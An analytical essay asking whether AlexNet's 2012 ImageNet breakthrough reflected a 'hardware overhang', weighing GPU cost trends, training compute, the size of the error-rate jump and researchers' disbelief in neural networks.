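The idea of an overhang comes from writing about human-level AI. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that computing hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting the theory right could bring a huge, sudden jump. The term "hardware overhang" was in use by October 2010, when *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarized a conference talk Sandberg had given with Carl Shulman. Their paper was *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010).

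Their argument depends on whether hardware or software limits AI progress. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little to run more copies. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, so they will have far more computing power than they need when they find it. Sandberg thought the record suggested that software was the limit. He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI.

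Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, made the same point in a 2011 talk that Wood (2011) describes in *Future technology*. Tallinn expected the first AI to run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* when discussing how suddenly AI might overtake people.

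The term has since picked up several meanings:

- AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for hardware that could run many copies of a powerful system as soon as the software exists.
- LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses it for new algorithms that exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.
- Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, uses it for an ability that people have had for some time without realizing it.
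- A participant in the online discussion *Taboo compute overhang* proposed that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

The AI Impacts definition hardly applies to AlexNet, because training the network took much more compute than running it. The other three definitions apply, but they lead to different answers.

### What could have been missing

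An overhang needs a missing piece, and for 2012 there are three candidates. The table assumes that usable graphics cards arrived in 2009.

| What lay idle | What was missing | When it arrived | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Labeled photographs | 2009–2010 | about 1 year |
| Hardware and photographs | Training methods | 2010–2012 | about 2 years |
| Hardware, photographs and methods | Someone to combine them | 2011 | about 1 year |

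GPUs had been good enough for deep learning for only about a year before ImageNet appeared, so they could not have sat idle for long for lack of photographs. A lack of photographs also doesn't explain the delay from 2010 to 2012, because every entrant in the ImageNet contest had them in those years.

If training methods were what had been missing, a large network without them could not have won even with 1.2 million images. The evidence on dropout is mixed. Subtracting the largest estimate of its benefit, 6.2 points, still leaves AlexNet two points ahead of the best hand-designed features, but an earlier Toronto network without dropout lost to those features. A network without dropout or ReLUs would probably have lost.

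The remaining possibility is that every component was available and nobody had combined them. By 2010, ReLUs had appeared in image recognition and the contest photographs were available. Krizhevsky's model of graphics card went on sale that November, and he started on ImageNet in 2011. A reader who commented on Understanding AI's history of AlexNet took this view and concluded, unusually, that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components didn't work separately, only in combination. But this explanation fails if dropout was indispensable, because Krizhevsky's group introduced it during the project, so a necessary component was missing beforehand.

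These waits are short, and short waits build up little spare hardware. If speed per dollar doubles every $d$ years, then hardware that is good enough in one year exceeds the requirement $w$ years later by a factor of

$$2^{w/d}.$$

GPU performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.3 from 2009 to 2012 if it doubled every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI estimates, or by 2.8 if it doubled every two years. At those rates, even a thousandfold excess would take 20 to 25 years to build up. The overhang of 2012 was therefore tiny in the sense that Tallinn and Sandberg had in mind.

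The overhang looks much larger if it is defined by how far training runs could be scaled up. Between AlexNet and Xception, the 2016 image network, more chips and longer training would have raised compute about 160-fold even if the chips hadn't improved. Not all of that increase was available immediately, because nobody in 2012 had software that could split one network efficiently over 60 graphics cards. But plenty of cards were available, and AlexNet used two. By this definition, AlexNet left almost all of the overhang unused, and other groups used it up over the next few years.

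### What an overhang predicts

While a necessary piece is missing, available computation keeps growing, but researchers can't put the extra to good use. When the piece arrives, they can quickly start using all the computation available. Performance should then jump, and other groups should soon be able to repeat the result on equipment they already own or can easily buy. Spending on computation should also rise, so that the computation in use grows faster than hardware improves until the surplus is gone.

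AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* says that the release of an overhang should appear on a graph as a steady trend, a pause, and then fast growth back to the old trend. Its author searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases of this pattern in which something external, such as a war or a ban, had caused the pause, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose very fast for two years, after drivers could get jet engines developed for aircraft.

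Before 2012, video games paid for the development of graphics cards, and neural networks were a negligible part of demand. The cards therefore kept improving whether or not anyone used them for neural networks. Jet engines likewise kept improving whether or not anyone was setting speed records in jet-powered cars, which make up almost none of the market. An overhang could therefore have built up, which might not happen when a technology is the main customer for the hardware it depends on.

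But the pause in neural network research had no external cause, so a better comparison is the study's example of optical cables. Most new generations of cable needed one significant change in design. The fourth needed three at once, so it took longer to arrive and then brought faster growth. The study does not count this as the kind of overhang it was looking for, because the difficulty of the technology caused the delay. If AlexNet likewise needed several changes at once, a long pause and a large jump would be normal even without much idle hardware.

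### Whether the gain was sudden

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* asks how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet's result was worth. The calculation extends the trend in the best top-5 error, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, in a straight line and compares it with AlexNet's 16.4%. For any scale $f$ on which to measure the error, the jump in years beyond the one that actually passed is

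$$\frac{f(16.4)-f(25.8)}{f(25.8)-f(28.2)}-1 .$$

The size of the 2012 jump depends on how progress is measured. Reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts considers the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error a more plausible scale than the error itself. The jump equals three years of progress on the plain error, four on the logarithm and six on the reciprocal. All three are below ten years, AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity.

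The trend is calculated from a single difference of 2.4 points, because there are only two earlier years. Putting other reasonable inputs into the same formula shows how much they would change the result.

| Input | Error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, 16.4% | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Official winning entry, 15.3% | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| A single AlexNet, 18.2% | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
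| Best 2011 error one point higher | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years |

If the 2011 winner had done one point worse, AlexNet would have met the ten-year threshold on the reciprocal scale. Comparing AlexNet with its 2012 rivals provides another check. The older methods had improved by two points in two years, and at that rate AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over the best of them equaled about ten years of progress. If the 2012 categories were three points harder, as the Xerox and INRIA results suggest, the older methods had really improved by about five points, and the lead equaled about four years of progress.

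The gain was sudden by the standards of the contest and can reasonably be estimated at three to ten years of progress. That is consistent with an overhang, but also with a better method and no idle hardware. Training compute did not make a matching jump in 2012, which counts against the idea that AlexNet suddenly drew on a large stock of unused compute.

A general reason to doubt that overhangs cause sudden gains is that someone will probably build a weaker system that uses part of the spare hardware before anyone builds one that uses all of it. This happened in the two years before AlexNet, when deep networks trained on graphics cards did well on digits, speech and traffic signs. Progress looks abrupt in the ImageNet contest partly because nobody entered a weaker convolutional network in 2011.

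### Quick repetition and rising spending

The prediction that others would quickly repeat the result clearly holds. In the plots in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, deep learning accounts for one or two attempts in 2012 and almost all of them a year later. The equipment was also ordinary, as Zeiler and Fergus needed only one graphics card for their 2013 network.

However, this result does little to separate the two views. If there had been no overhang and cards had only just become good enough in 2012, other laboratories would have caught up just as fast, because anyone could buy the cards and Krizhevsky had published his code. The quick repetition does rule out the possibility that AlexNet depended on equipment only Toronto had.

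Spending also rose as predicted, roughly tripling each year by Epoch AI's estimate. But any convincing success would have attracted money, whether or not hardware had been idle beforehand.

What should set an overhang apart is that the growth ends. If budgets rise by 0.49 powers of ten a year, a 160-fold reserve lasts

$$\frac{\log_{10}160}{0.49}\approx 4.5\ \text{years},$$

or until about 2017. After that, compute should have grown only about as fast as hardware improved. Instead it was still doubling roughly every five to six months in the 2020s. An overhang may have supplied the first few years of growth, but companies must have paid for the rest by buying chips that did not exist in 2012.

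### The case for a threshold

The main objection to the overhang view is that enough computing power and enough images had only just become available. If there had been a large surplus, the first successful network should have had room to spare, but Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their 2012 paper that its size was "limited mainly by the amount of memory available on current GPUs" and by how long they were willing to let it train. Dive into Deep Learning likewise credits GPUs with reducing the training time from months to days, a speedup that hardware had only recently made possible.

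Sandberg's test makes the objection more precise. If hardware limits progress, the first success should come "pretty close to the limits of what researchers can afford". AlexNet was at the limit of what two gaming cards could handle, but the cards cost about $1,000, far less than researchers could afford. The Bonn laboratory had 16 cards in 2009. So in 2012 AlexNet was close to the limit of what a student working at home could afford, but not close to the limit for the field as a whole.

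There are other signs that resources were going unused. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Understanding AI, downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, the same years in which graphics cards became good enough for AlexNet. The conference that accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 gave it a poster instead of a talk. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010, and there were fewer entries in 2011. The CUDA figures cover every kind of scientific computing, so they are only indirect evidence about neural networks. The falling interest in the contest is stronger evidence, because it shows that researchers who had the photographs were not rushing to use them.

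### Stronger computers existed earlier

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist trained in computer science, makes a point against the threshold view in an article for Ars Technica on how neural networks work. More powerful computers than Krizhevsky's already existed five and even ten years earlier. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest supercomputer of 2002, ran the standard benchmark at about 36 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, AlexNet's training would have taken

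$$\frac{4.7\times10^{17}}{3.6\times10^{13}}\approx 13{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or less than four hours. A neural network would have used the machine less efficiently than the benchmark did, but even at a tenth of the speed the run would have taken only a day and a half. Krizhevsky's whole year of tuning, at up to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, would have taken ten days at full speed and a little over three months at a tenth of it.

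So by 2002 the world had enough raw computing power for AlexNet. Around 2009, a laboratory or a student could afford that much computing power without asking anyone's permission. This mattered because researchers have to persuade a supercomputer's owners that a project is worth the time, and in 2002 few people would have made that case for neural networks.

Lee's argument works better for 2007 than for 2002, because a contest-sized set of labeled photographs was probably not possible until about 2006. He accepts a similar limit in his history for Understanding AI, where he writes that in the early 1990s LeCun would have lacked the images even with a big enough supercomputer.

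### Disbelief as a missing piece

If supercomputers could have trained AlexNet in 2007, and small clusters of graphics cards could have done so in 2009, part of the delay may have been because researchers didn't expect it to work. Jones calls this situation an overhang.

Krizhevsky and colleagues write at the start of their 2017 prologue that, at about the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that such a system had to be carefully designed by hand. They assumed that nobody would ever solve object recognition just by showing a network pictures labeled with the names of the objects in them.

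One rejected paper is weak evidence, and the account comes from allies of LeCun who had since been proved right. But Lee's account is independent evidence of the same attitude. He took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in the fall of 2008, and both the lecture and the textbook gave him the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Li's team was assembling ImageNet in the same building and, Lee writes, was hardly thinking about neural networks.

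A second belief, that deep networks could not learn from random initial weights, was common even among people who liked neural networks. It probably influenced Google's 16,000-core project, which learned its features without labels although it had plenty of images and about as much computation as AlexNet. Cireşan's group had already shown by then that the belief was wrong for digit recognition.

Disbelief can disappear faster than the other obstacles. Learning a new method or collecting a million photographs takes time, but a single convincing result can change people's minds within weeks. When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Most entrants in the next year's contest had to drop systems they had spent years on, so the change there was about as fast as anyone could have managed.

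The doubters were partly right, because on the small datasets of the 2000s a large network would have lost to hand-designed features. Their disbelief resulted largely from the shortage of data and computation, so treating it as an independent cause of the delay would count the shortage twice. It was a separate cause only in the years when it persisted after the shortage had ended.

Any overhang was short for a team that needed the ImageNet contest photographs and a GPU like Krizhevsky's. Both were available by the end of 2010, and the project took about a year, so a team that believed in it could have finished by the end of 2011 and won the contest at most one year earlier.

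Disbelief caused a longer delay if it also held back the collection of photographs. If vision researchers had believed in large datasets, one the size of the ImageNet contest's could have been ready when usable graphics cards arrived in 2009. With a year for tuning, a result like AlexNet's might then have come in 2010, two years early, if the team could have achieved it without dropout.
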